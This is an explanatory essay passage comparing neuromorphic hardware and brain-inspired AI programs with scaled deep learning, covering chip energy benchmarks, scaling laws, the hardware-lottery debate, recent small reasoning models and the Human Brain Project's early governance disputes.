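| Recognising handwritten digits presented as a sequence | Loihi | GPU, one input at a time | Energy-delay product about 60,000 times lower |
| The same task | Loihi | GPU, many inputs at a time | About 37 times lower |
| Robot navigation | Loihi | Small GPU for mobile devices | About 83 times lower, at similar speed |
| Networks converted from ordinary ones, for images and sound | Loihi | Various conventional chips | Up to 100 times less energy, but large networks run much more slowly |
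| Starting a reply to a 500-token prompt | Loihi 2 | Jetson Orin Nano, a small GPU system, with a different model | 99 milliseconds against 659 |
| Running a transformer | Calculated, no chip | The same type of network with low-precision numbers | Slightly less energy for arithmetic, more in total |

The first two rows differ only in how the GPU works. A GPU can fetch a set of weights from memory once and apply it to a whole batch of inputs. Suppose fetching the weights takes 100 units of energy and the arithmetic for each input takes 1. A single input then uses 101 units, while each input in a batch of 100 uses 2. A company with millions of users can nearly always fill a batch, but a robot that has to react to its surroundings can't wait for 99 more inputs.

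The energy advantage of neuromorphic chips also depends on network size. *A Long Short-Term Memory for AI Applications in Spike-based Neuromorphic Hardware* (2021) reports that a recurrent network on Loihi used over 1,000 times less energy than a conventional equivalent processing one input at a time, and less than a GPU processing 100 at a time. It attributes much of this to the network's small size, since it fitted on one of Loihi's 128 cores. Larger networks have to send spikes between chips, over links with about a thirtieth of the capacity of those inside a chip. Converted networks with more layers also need more time steps to reach full accuracy.

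Another problem is that researchers often compare spiking networks with ordinary networks that nobody has optimised for energy, as *Is Conventional SNN Really Efficient?* (2023) points out. The standard optimisation is quantization, which stores numbers in fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 32. For a fair comparison with a spiking network that runs for T steps, the 2023 paper gives the ordinary network T bits, while Yan, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives*, give it log₂(T + 1) bits, rounded up. For 15 steps, the first method gives 15 bits and the second gives 4. Yan and colleagues' figure is the right one for networks in which only the number of spikes matters, and it makes the ordinary network use much less energy. They still find some conditions under which spiking networks use less.

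Spikes let a chip replace a multiplication and addition, which the STEP comparison puts at 4.6 picojoules, with a simple addition at 0.9, saving 3.7 picojoules. But reading a single bit from a 16-megabyte cache takes 3.12 picojoules, so reading an 8-bit number takes about 25. A spiking network has to keep updating its neurons' voltages, and a few extra memory accesses can use up all the energy it saved on arithmetic.

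This calculation is a good reason to be wary of energy claims that count only arithmetic, but it can't be used to judge neuromorphic chips, because their memories are much smaller and much closer to the circuits that use them. Their problem is the energy overhead of each operation. Davies and colleagues acknowledge that one synaptic operation on Loihi takes more energy than a multiplication and addition on a typical chip designed for ordinary neural networks, because Loihi has to handle irregular connections. Loihi uses less energy overall only when most of its neurons are silent most of the time.

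### Why memory set the limit

Keeping memory beside computation saves energy, but only for a network that fits into that memory. TrueNorth has 256 million synapses. For a model with a trillion weights, at one synapse per weight,

1,000,000,000,000 / 256,000,000 ≈ 3,900 chips

That is just to store the weights, at very low precision. Modha had a similar system in mind in 2014, when IBM was aiming for a rack of 4,096 chips with a trillion synapses that would draw about 4 kilowatts. In practice, when IBM's engineers later ran ordinary image networks on TrueNorth, each weight could be −1, 0 or +1 and took up two synapses, which would double the total to about 7,800 chips.

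A GPU keeps most of its data in separate memory chips, which take more energy to reach than on-chip memory but hold far more. At 4 bits each, a trillion weights take up 500 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre GPU, has 80 gigabytes, so seven of them could store the whole model. Processing requests in batches spreads the energy used to fetch the weights over many users. This made GPUs much better suited than TrueNorth to large models with many users.

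### From TrueNorth to NorthPole

IBM's team specified TrueNorth in 2011, a year before convolutional networks took off in image recognition. By 2016 the team had found a way to run these networks on the chip. In *Convolutional Networks for Fast, Energy-Efficient Neuromorphic Computing*, Esser, Merolla and colleagues (2016) trained networks on GPUs using the surrogate slope described above, and restricted the weights and connections to those TrueNorth could handle.

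The team tested the networks on eight image and sound datasets. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, a single chip classified 1,249 images a second on 204 milliwatts, with 83.4 per cent accuracy. The best comparable conventional network scored 91.7 per cent. A larger version of the chip network reached 89.3 per cent, but the team could only simulate it because it needed about eight chips. On the much easier task of telling speech from background noise, a single chip used 26 milliwatts and slightly beat the conventional result.

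These are good results for so little power, though the figures leave out the sensors, the conversion of images into spikes and communication with the rest of a device. IEEE Spectrum's *Neuromorphic Chips Are Destined for Deep Learning—or Obscurity* reported that Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, thought the energy advantage disappears once accuracy is taken into account. The article gives no measurements to support this, and Dally was defending Nvidia's main product, but the gap in accuracy on CIFAR-10 was real.

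The same IBM group then changed direction with NorthPole, a chip presented in 2023 that keeps memory beside computation but runs ordinary neural networks without spikes. Modha (2023), in *NorthPole*, lists what the team took from the brain, including many small cores working in parallel, low-precision arithmetic, local memory, and separate networks for short and long connections, but the list does not include spikes. Modha explains that the brain has huge numbers of slow neurons, each with its own fixed synapses, whereas silicon is better suited to fewer, faster units. Copying the brain's arrangement directly wastes silicon, so NorthPole reuses the same circuits for different parts of a network.

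IBM's paper in Science, *Neural inference at the frontier of energy, space, and time*, reports that NorthPole ran ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on 25 times as many images per joule as a GPU made with a comparable 12-nanometre process, with a delay 22 times shorter. Matching the manufacturing process is a sensible way to compare architectures, but it meant choosing an older GPU. The Next Platform discusses Nvidia's V100 as the equivalent. IBM also put NorthPole's speed at about 4,000 times TrueNorth's.

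NorthPole can run language models too, given enough chips. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that runs a model with 3 billion weights on 16 cards, each with one chip. It produces each token, or word fragment, in under a millisecond while drawing 672 watts. A model with 8 billion weights takes 84 cards, and one with 120 billion would take 440.

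The reason is again memory. Each NorthPole chip has 192 megabytes for weights and intermediate results, so 8 billion weights at 4 bits each would fill about 21 chips. But the system also has to store the text so far for each of its 28 simultaneous users, which takes more memory even with a limit of 2,048 tokens, or a few pages, per user. A trillion 4-bit weights would fill about 2,600 chips, not counting the memory for users' text.

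Modha, in *About Me*, claims that NorthPole is 70 times more energy-efficient than recent GPUs at running language models "at the same latency". The latency condition matters because a GPU has to use very small batches to answer within a millisecond or so, and it is least efficient with small batches. The claim is relevant to a company that needs instant replies from a small model, but much less relevant to one that wants to serve a very large model as cheaply as possible.

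NorthPole's results suggest that local memory and low precision improve efficiency more than spikes do. This evidence is limited because the team changed several things at once, including the manufacturing process, and nobody has built a spiking version of NorthPole. Local memory and low precision are also not specific to brains. Designers of conventional AI chips adopted low precision because neural networks tolerate it, and Modha told the journal PNAS that the NorthPole team is "driven not so much by neuroscience" as by the mathematical potential of the architecture. The best evidence for spikes is still Loihi's performance on small tasks, where directly trained networks with few, well-timed spikes beat conventional hardware by large margins.

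### Software, customers and benchmarks

In 2017 Furber told a workshop that there was "no compelling demonstration of a high-volume application" in which neuromorphic chips did better than the alternative. TrueNorth had by then reached more than 130 users at over 40 universities and research centres, according to IEEE Spectrum. A researcher at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, whose group had run networks on TrueNorth, said that choosing a suitable network and moving it to the chip was still a challenge. GPUs had mature programming tools and many engineers who knew how to use them.

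Neuromorphic chips had a small market, so few people wrote software tools for them, and the poor software kept the market small. This resembles the "hardware lottery", the idea that some research directions win because they suit existing hardware.

The choice of benchmarks also put neuromorphic chips at a disadvantage. Their designers had no agreed application, so when deep learning took off, many adopted it as the test of success. Davies and colleagues call it naive to expect spiking networks to beat specialised chips at the task those chips were designed for. This is a good reason not to dismiss neuromorphic computing altogether, but a weaker defence of neuromorphic chips as a route to leading AI, because customers wanted to run deep learning.

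NorthPole helps separate these causes. IBM designed the chip without spikes, which removed the main difficulty in training and made standard networks much easier to run. It was also efficient on a popular benchmark. But it remained a research prototype that could run models and not train them, and large models needed hundreds of chips. Training difficulties therefore can't be the whole explanation. Memory and the advantages of an established product would probably have kept GPUs ahead even if spiking networks had been easy to train.

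### Neuromorphic hardware in 2026

Intel delivered its largest neuromorphic system, Hala Point, to Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. According to the press release *Intel Builds World's Largest Neuromorphic System to Enable More Sustainable AI* on wallstreet-online, it holds 1,152 Loihi 2 chips in a case the size of a microwave oven, with 1.15 billion neurons, 128 billion synapses and a maximum power of 2,600 watts. At one weight per synapse, a trillion weights would need eight such systems, or about 9,200 chips. New Electronics' *Intel builds world's largest neuromorphic system* reports an efficiency of up to 15 trillion operations per second per watt without batching, but this relies on networks in which as few as one in ten possible connections exist. In mid-2026 Intel still presented Loihi 2 as its research chip on its *Neuromorphic Computing* page.

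SpiNNcloud Systems, a spin-off from the Technical University of Dresden, is bringing SpiNNaker2 to market and has worked on pilot projects with BMW and Infineon. Pipa and colleagues report that interest within the Human Brain Project shifted from modelling the brain to AI as the AI industry grew. Modha left IBM in July 2026, after leading its brain-inspired computing project for 22 years, and founded a new company in August. Modha says the IBM project had received more than $225 million since 2008, mostly from the US defence department. That is more than twice the total listed in DARPA's budget books for SyNAPSE's four best-documented years.

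Some researchers have added spikes to existing large language models instead of designing a new kind of model around spikes. A team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences released two such models in 2025, with 7 billion and 76 billion weights, after adapting them on several hundred GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX. *SpikingBrain* (2025) reports that the two models matched many open models while using less than 2 per cent of the usual training data. They needed so little data because someone else had already done most of the training.

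*SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) converted Qwen3-4B, an ordinary Chinese language model, along with a version that handles images. Together, the conversions took fewer than 7,000 GPU-hours. The converted text model kept over 95 per cent of the original's average performance on general benchmarks and began its answers up to ten times faster on inputs of four million tokens.

That speed comes from replacing the part of the network that compares every token with every other, which becomes very slow on long texts, rather than from spikes. The team measured the gain on ordinary GPUs. Spikes are only an optional way of representing numbers when the model runs on a neuromorphic chip. In a simulation, using spikes cut power by a little under half compared with 8-bit arithmetic. Pan and colleagues say they had to simplify the neurons because the feedback and all-or-nothing signals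 of standard spiking neurons suit large-scale training poorly. SpikingBrain is thus an add-on to scaled deep learning, and most of its abilities come from a conventional model.

### The case for sensors and robots

The case for neuromorphic computing is strongest outside the data centre. A normal camera sends complete pictures at fixed intervals, even if nothing has moved. In an event camera, each pixel sends a signal only when its brightness changes, so the output already resembles spikes. A spiking chip can process these signals as they arrive, without first assembling them into pictures. Davies and colleagues consider event cameras by far the most important practical result of three decades of analogue neuromorphic research, and counted at least five companies commercialising them in 2021.

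Robots also must react quickly on limited battery power. They can't collect large batches, and their networks can often be small, so two of the GPU's main advantages don't apply. The 83-fold gain in robot navigation came from this kind of task. Davies and colleagues regard Loihi's results as a lower limit on what the architecture can do, because a small team produced them on a research budget. That is plausible, but conventional low-power chips have kept improving too.

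The broader argument is about energy. *Spike-based neuromorphic computing* (Gebregiorgis, Yousefzadeh and colleagues) points out that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, while training a large language model takes thousands of GPUs that draw 300 to 700 watts each. The brain proves that far more efficient computing is physically possible, but its efficiency may not come from spikes, since it also differs from a GPU in its materials, slow speed and local memory. If electricity becomes the main limit on AI, chip designers will have a strong incentive to copy whichever of these features saves the most energy, and NorthPole shows that they may leave out the spikes.

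## Why did scaled deep learning pull ahead, and was it bound to?

Developers of scaled deep learning had a single score they could improve by spending more, and they could roughly predict how much a given sum would improve it. None of the brain-inspired programs had anything comparable, which explains much of deep learning's lead. Researchers disagree about the rest, especially about whether deep learning won because it was the better method or because it happened to suit the chips already on sale.

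### One number to improve

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token in text it has not seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The loss for "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to that word after "I really like". A probability of 10 per cent gives a loss of 2.30, and 20 per cent gives 1.61. The model's loss on a test set, also known as log-perplexity, is the average over all the tokens.

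In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that most modern AI techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data, a stage called pretraining. Developers then use methods such as reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, to turn the predictor into an assistant that can write code or solve problems.

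Backpropagation adjusts all the weights to lower the loss, so nobody has to decide which part of the network should handle grammar. It also lets teams work separately, because better data and better network designs both lower the same loss. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested how well such gains combine. They took a published training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on different combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Adding the recipe's effect to the data's effect explained 88 per cent of the variation in scores.

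Better data reduced the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The models were small, and Patel and Han suspect that data quality matters less for large ones. They also think that research on network design was valuable mainly because it kept training from breaking down as models grew, which made it possible to use more computing power.

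Blue Brain's researchers had no such score for usefulness, since they optimised their model for likeness to real tissue.

### Forecasting the return on a larger model

Scaling laws describe how loss falls as developers use more computing power, more data or more weights. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that for well-chosen model sizes and enough data, the loss L follows a power law in the computing power C:

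L = (310,000,000 / C)^0.050

C is in petaflop-days, and one petaflop-day is a day's work for a computer that performs a million billion operations a second. The formula gives:

| Computing power (petaflop-days) | Predicted loss | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 7.0% |
| 10 | 2.37 | 9.4% |
| 100 | 2.11 | 12.1% |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 15.2% |

Each tenfold increase in computing power lowers the loss by 11 per cent, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much computing power. The gains per token are small, but they compound over a passage. For a text of 100 tokens, the second model in the table assigns the actual wording more than three trillion times the probability that the first does.

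The trend held over many orders of magnitude, and the shape of the network hardly mattered. When Kaplan and colleagues changed the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40, the loss changed by only a few per cent. A company could therefore train some small models and extrapolate from them to estimate how well a much larger one would perform, without first needing a new idea.

Their advice on how to spend the money turned out to be wrong. For a tenfold increase in budget, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times more data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, traced the error partly to the use of one fixed training schedule for all models, which made short training runs look worse than they were. After training more than 400 models, they concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. They fitted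 the formula

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. E is a floor, because even a perfect model can't predict everything that people write.

The formula implied that Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion weights, should have been a quarter of the size and trained on about four times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues then trained such a model, Chinchilla, with the same amount of computing as Gopher, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. This is strong evidence for the formula because they made the prediction before they trained Chinchilla.

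Developers no longer closely follow Chinchilla's recipe of about 20 training tokens per weight. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this ratio is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A company with many users would rather have a smaller model that is cheaper to run, so it trains that model on many more tokens. According to Patel and Han, developers exceed the recipe's ratio by up to 100 times.

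The forecasts are also less reliable than the word "law" suggests. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula poorly predicts training runs larger than those used to fit it, and that the errors grow as the gap in computing power widens. But even a rough forecast is useful to an investor. Nobody could have told the Human Brain Project's funders how much more capable a simulated circuit would become with ten times as many neurons.

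### The faster fall in loss since early 2026

In November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on some of the company's own code that it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. This means the typical probability that a model gives to the correct token rose by about 2 per cent a year at the earlier rate and rises by 17 per cent a year at the later rate.

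A power law doesn't predict this bend in the curve. If computing power grows by the same factor every year, the yearly fall in loss should slowly shrink. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a mundane explanation: OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied the accumulated research all at once. The data fit this account fairly well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the bend may instead be an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the test set was small.

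Pretraining also accounts for only part of the progress. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capabilities index, and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) estimates that the capabilities of open-weight models at a fixed loss have risen about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models.

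This may partly explain why capability indices show no sudden bend in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports another hypothesis from METR, that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Jared Kaplan, the lead author of the 2020 study and now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning. A rival to deep learning therefore has to catch up with an approach that is improving in at least two ways, one of which may be speeding up.

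### The bitter lesson and the hardware lottery

The best-known argument that deep learning won on merit comes from *The Bitter Lesson*, a short 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first built human knowledge into their systems, which helped for a while. General methods that could use more computing power, chiefly search and learning, then overtook those systems. The lecture notes *Scaling Laws* treat the power laws as empirical support for Sutton's view. If Sutton is right, designs that build in a theory of how the brain works should do well at first and then lose to methods that learn more from data.

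In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that an idea can also win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. One of Hooker's examples is the capsule network, a design meant to help computers recognise objects from different angles. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs, because some of its steps aren't simple block multiplications. A new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so few people will build one for an unproven idea. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that text diffusion, an alternative to the usual way of generating text, could similarly lose out because chip designers are optimising for transformers.

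The economist W. Brian Arthur showed in the 1980s how a small early lead can become permanent. In Arthur's model, people choose between two technologies, and each technology becomes more valuable as more people use it. Users of a popular chip, for instance, get better software. Suppose the values are:

| | Value of technology A | Value of technology B |
|---|---|---|
| People who prefer A | 10 + number of A users | 7.5 + number of B users |
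| People who prefer B | 7.5 + number of A users | 10 + number of B users |

People arrive one at a time in random order, and at first they choose what they prefer. Once A is three users ahead, even a person who prefers B gets more from A, since 7.5 + 3 is greater than 10, so everyone chooses A from then on. The same happens with B if it gets three users ahead.

If both technologies start with no users and half the population prefers each, A wins half the time. If A starts with two users, its chance rises to 83 per cent. If 60 per cent of people prefer B, A wins only 23 per cent of the time from an even start, but 63 per cent of the time with a two-user lead. So with that lead, A would usually beat the technology that most people prefer.

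Deep learning had a lead of this kind because gamers had already paid for the development of GPUs. But the users in Arthur's model are small and choose among technologies as they are, whereas a rich sponsor can pay to overcome an early disadvantage. DARPA, the EU, IBM and Intel all tried this with neuromorphic chips. They spent little compared with the investment in GPUs, so their failure is only moderate evidence against lock-in.

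### When neural networks were the minority path

Deep learning is itself the best example of a hardware lottery. Most of its main components, including backpropagation and convolutional networks, were ready by 1989, but Hooker estimates that researchers took about three decades to widely accept deep networks as promising. For much of that time, most AI researchers wrote explicit rules and logic in the programming languages LISP and Prolog, which were poorly suited to neural networks.

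Ordinary processors were a bigger obstacle. They handled instructions largely one after another, and moving data to and from memory took too long for networks with many layers. In the 1980s and 1990s, several groups built special hardware for neural networks, but too few people bought it to pay for further versions. Researchers began using GPUs for neural networks in the 2000s. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats, and a year later another team did the same task with four GPUs and two processor cores.

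This history makes it harder to use the brain-inspired programs as an argument against minority approaches. Neural networks were themselves a poorly funded, brain-inspired minority approach, and a funder in 2000 who supported only the mainstream would have turned them down. It would be equally wrong to conclude that neglected ideas usually win, since people remember neural networks because they succeeded.

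A better lesson is that neural networks proved themselves quickly once they had suitable hardware. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered ImageNet, a public image-recognition contest, with a convolutional network they had trained on two gaming GPUs. The correct label was missing from its top five guesses for 15 per cent of the images, against 26 per cent for the next-best entry. The Human Brain Project had far more money, but no public contest could have shown that its models were becoming more intelligent.

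### Telling merit from lock-in

If deep learning won because of its hardware, rival designs should do about as well when researchers compare them by the number of arithmetic operations used instead of time or money, and should still do worse if deep learning won on merit. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know how an idea would have fared on different hardware, but these comparisons can answer part of the question.

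*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, by counting the operations each needed to reach the same loss. LSTMs needed 7.9 times as many operations as transformers to reach a modest loss and 29 times as many to reach a lower one. Extrapolated to the computing power in use in 2017, when transformers appeared, the gap was about 77 times. These counts leave out a further advantage of transformers, which suit GPUs better because they can process many tokens at once during training.

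This is good evidence that transformers won partly on merit, but it is limited because the largest model had only 29 million weights and the team used an LSTM without later improvements. The result also means that a small test can badly underestimate an idea whose advantage grows with scale. Advocates of a brain-inspired design could fairly argue this, but they would need to show that the gap was closing as their models grew.

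Transformers replaced LSTMs within a few years, so lock-in to a particular kind of network was weak. Both ran on GPUs, so nobody had to build a new chip or rewrite all the software. Spiking networks faced much stronger lock-in because they needed new chips and new software. A fair test would train spiking and ordinary networks at several sizes, run each on the hardware that suits it best, and compare how much each improves per unit of energy. Existing comparisons are less systematic, but they don't favour spiking networks at scale, since Loihi's energy advantage tends to shrink as networks get larger.

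Hooker has since questioned scaling itself. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* gives two of Hooker's examples: Llama-3 with 8 billion weights outperforms Falcon with 180 billion, and Aya 23 with 8 billion beats BLOOM with 176 billion. These are good reasons not to judge a model by its size, but they don't favour a different kind of AI, because the smaller models are also transformers trained on huge amounts of text.

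Merit and lock-in probably explain different parts of deep learning's success. Once parallel computing became cheap, some general method that learned from large amounts of data was likely to win, because it could use the extra computing power to get better results. The timing of that win and the design of the winning method depended more on the available hardware. Without graphics chips developed for games, the breakthrough of 2012 might have come years later. Neuromorphic engineers can reasonably blame some of their difficulties on this hardware lottery, but brain simulation researchers can't, because no chip would have given their models a useful goal.

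### What deep learning owes to neuroscience

Neural networks plainly borrowed from the brain, but it is less clear that neuroscience has regularly supplied AI with usable ideas. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, which came out of a US National Science Foundation workshop, Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) argue that the major advances in AI all began with neuroscience. The evidence for this is much stronger for some advances than for others.

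| Idea | Link to the brain | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial neuron | McCulloch and Pitts simplified real neurons, and Frank Rosenblatt made the result into a machine that learned | Strong |
| Convolutional network | Kunihiko Fukushima based an early version on Hubel and Wiesel's account of the visual system; Yann LeCun trained such networks with backpropagation | Strong for the structure, weak for the training |
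| Temporal-difference learning, which learns from changes in predicted reward | Sutton and Andrew Barto drew on the psychology of animal learning; neuroscientists later found that dopamine neurons send a similar signal | Mostly from psychology |
| Experience replay, which trains a system again on stored experiences | Long-Ji Lin used it as an engineering method in the early 1990s; DeepMind later compared it to replay in the hippocampus | Weak |
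| Attention in transformers | The brain also processes some inputs selectively, but the method grew out of machine translation | Weak |

In a 2024 article, *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, the neuroscientist Samuel Gershman accepts that the brain loosely inspired AI researchers, but argues that engineers or psychologists usually developed an algorithm first and neuroscientists then used it to explain what they saw in the brain. Temporal-difference learning fits this description well. Zador and colleagues list it among neuroscience's contributions to AI, although they acknowledge that Sutton and Barto worked out the signal independently.

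Neuroscience can still be useful to AI under Gershman's account. Finding a known algorithm in the brain is a reason to think that it can work in a capable, general system, and may encourage researchers to persist with it. But large neuroscience-first programs promised new technology from new measurements, which is a different benefit. The two strongest examples in the table also came from simple ideas that people could write down without a connectome or a detailed simulation.

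NeuroAI advocates reply that the past is a poor guide, because neuroscientists now have much better tools and AI still lacks important abilities. In 2023, Anthony Zador and many colleagues argued that researchers should study the skills animals share, such as moving about and handling objects, and proposed an "embodied Turing test" in which an artificial animal must behave like a real one. The 2026 paper lists three gaps that its contributors think scaling alone is unlikely to close: skill in the physical world, continued learning after training ends, and efficient use of energy and data.

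The case for continued learning is the most specific. The hippocampus appears to learn individual events quickly, while the cortex learns general patterns slowly, and replay during sleep transfers memories between them. An engineer could try to build a system with similar fast and slow memories. Most current models have fixed weights once training ends. The 2026 paper describes longer inputs and access to outside documents as workarounds that don't change what the model has learned.

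The argument that scaling can't close these gaps is weaker. Its main support is historical. The paper says that none of the major designs in AI emerged from scaling an earlier one, and that industry "scaled them but did not generate them". The second claim is wrong about the most important recent design, the transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017. The first claim is a fair reason to think the next major advance may need a new idea, but it doesn't show that the idea will come from the brain.

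### Two recent challengers

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) seemed to be a striking success for brain-like architecture when its developers released it in June 2025. IBM's *What is a hierarchical reasoning model (HRM)?* describes a fast module for detailed calculations and a slower one that guides it, a structure inspired by how the brain processes information at different speeds. An outer loop repeats the whole process to refine the answer. With only 27 million weights, HRM beat much larger models, including OpenAI's o3, on some difficult puzzles.

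One of HRM's tests was ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that require the solver to work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new one. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, repeated the test and then ran ablations, which remove or replace one part of a system at a time to see how much it contributes. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* confirmed that HRM did very well for its size, scoring 32 per cent on the first version of the benchmark, though only 2 per cent on the harder second version.

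But the brain-inspired hierarchy contributed very little. When the team replaced it with an ordinary transformer of similar size, performance hardly changed. The outer loop made a large difference, especially during training, and so did training on altered copies of the puzzles. HRM gained little from practising on other tasks. ARC Prize found that most of its performance came from memorising solutions to the tasks in the evaluation, so the result was weaker evidence of general reasoning than it first appeared.

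The Tiny Recursive Model, a simpler successor, supports this reading. It replaces the two modules with one network of about 7 million weights that repeatedly improves its answer. ARC Prize reports that it scored about 45 per cent on the first version of ARC-AGI and 8 per cent on the second. These scores may not be strictly comparable with HRM's, but the model did well without the hierarchy.

The Tiny Recursive Model also has weaknesses. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that taking a vote among 1,000 attempts raised accuracy by almost 11 percentage points over a single attempt. The model also receives a label that identifies each puzzle, and when the researchers replaced this label with a blank or random one, accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to solve particular puzzles it recognised by label, which is much less useful than solving new ones. Both small models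 still made a contribution by drawing attention to repeated refinement as a way to improve answers with little compute. Mainstream models can use this idea too, and it doesn't depend on copying the brain.

The Thousand Brains Project departs much further from deep learning. It builds on a theory by Jeff Hawkins, who founded Numenta and argues that systems built on it would be safer. He proposes that the cortex consists of many similar columns, that each learns its own models of objects by tracking where a sensor is as it moves over them, and that the columns then vote on what the object is. The project began at Numenta and became an independent non-profit. Its software, Monty, is open source.

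In tests published in 2025, Monty learned to recognise 77 household objects and their orientation in a simulator. It stores what it learns about each object separately, so it can add a new one without the forgetting that often affects neural networks, and it needs few examples. Both are advantages for a robot that has to learn as it works. But leading AI models perform a far wider range of tasks, and these tests don't show how Monty's abilities grow with more data and computing power. A scaling curve would be more informative than another demonstration, even if its early points were poor.

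## How were the programs' goals set, and how were they governed?

The brain-inspired programs had no measure of progress comparable to deep learning's falling loss, so a lot depended on how their goals were worded and who could change them. The Human Brain Project is the best-documented case, because its members fought over both in public.

### A competition that rewarded big promises

In 2009 the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, began planning a competition for "flagship" research projects worth at least €1 billion each. In Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong*, the journalist Stefan Theil describes the flagships as industrial policy as much as science. Officials feared that Europe was falling behind the United States in computing, and they believed a ten-year plan could produce disruptive technology.

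Henry Markram was already offering such a plan. In a TED talk that year, he said that scientists could simulate the human brain on a supercomputer within ten years, and suggested that the model might even be conscious. Many neuroscientists thought this was out of reach, but the competition gave applicants good reasons to promise more. Christoph Ebell, who became the project's executive director after the dispute, told Theil that someone in a meeting asks for a more exciting write-up, everyone starts repeating the stronger version, and the money at stake keeps the cycle going. Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist outside the project, told Scientific American in 2023 that it might not have won funding without a "ridiculously ambitious goal".

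In January 2013, a jury of 25 experts chose two winners from six finalists: the Human Brain Project and a project to develop uses for graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick. The jurors came from different fields, and at least one was a neuroscientist. The European Commission never published their names, saying it wanted to protect them from repercussions. A mixed jury like this can judge how valuable a simulated brain would be, but it is not well qualified to judge whether anyone can build one.

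The Human Brain Project began with goals of different sizes. Markram had promised the public a simulated human brain. The grant proposal, which Pipa and colleagues quote in their assessment for the Commission, aimed to build an "integrated ICT infrastructure" for brain research and "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". An assessor could check only the infrastructure after ten years, because the proposal's goal of emulation had no date. This is one reason people still disagree about whether the project succeeded. Its assessors looked mainly at the infrastructure, while many critics remembered the promise of a simulated brain.

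### Three directors and the loss of cognitive neuroscience

The project started in October 2013 under a three-person executive committee of Markram, the neuroscientist Richard Frackowiak and the physicist Karlheinz Meier. In *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?*, Frégnac and Laurent (2014), two neuroscientists who had joined the project, asked why the Commission had given nearly all the power over a huge public project to one institution and three scientists, two of whom worked there. They pointed out that even grants of a few tens of thousands of euros usually come with strict oversight.

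A mediation committee later confirmed much of this. According to Theil, the mediators found that the three men controlled the board of directors, and therefore how the project divided its money among 112 institutions. The decisions benefited their own projects and those of several other board members. Markram also sat on all the advisory boards while reporting to them. Peter Dayan, a committee member, could not remember a project of this size being run so badly. Dayan had signed the protest letter against the project, so he was not neutral, but 25 of the 27 mediators supported the findings.

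The crisis came at the end of May 2014, less than eight months after the launch, when the executive decided to drop the cognitive neuroscience subproject from the project's second phase. Cognitive neuroscience studies how the brain makes decisions, controls emotions and performs other mental tasks. The decision removed 18 laboratories. Stanislas Dehaene, who led the subproject, withdrew on 30 May. Nature's *Row hits flagship brain plan* reports that Dehaene complained of bureaucracy and a lack of "transparent democratic reviewing", and saw no need to rewrite the project months after it had begun.

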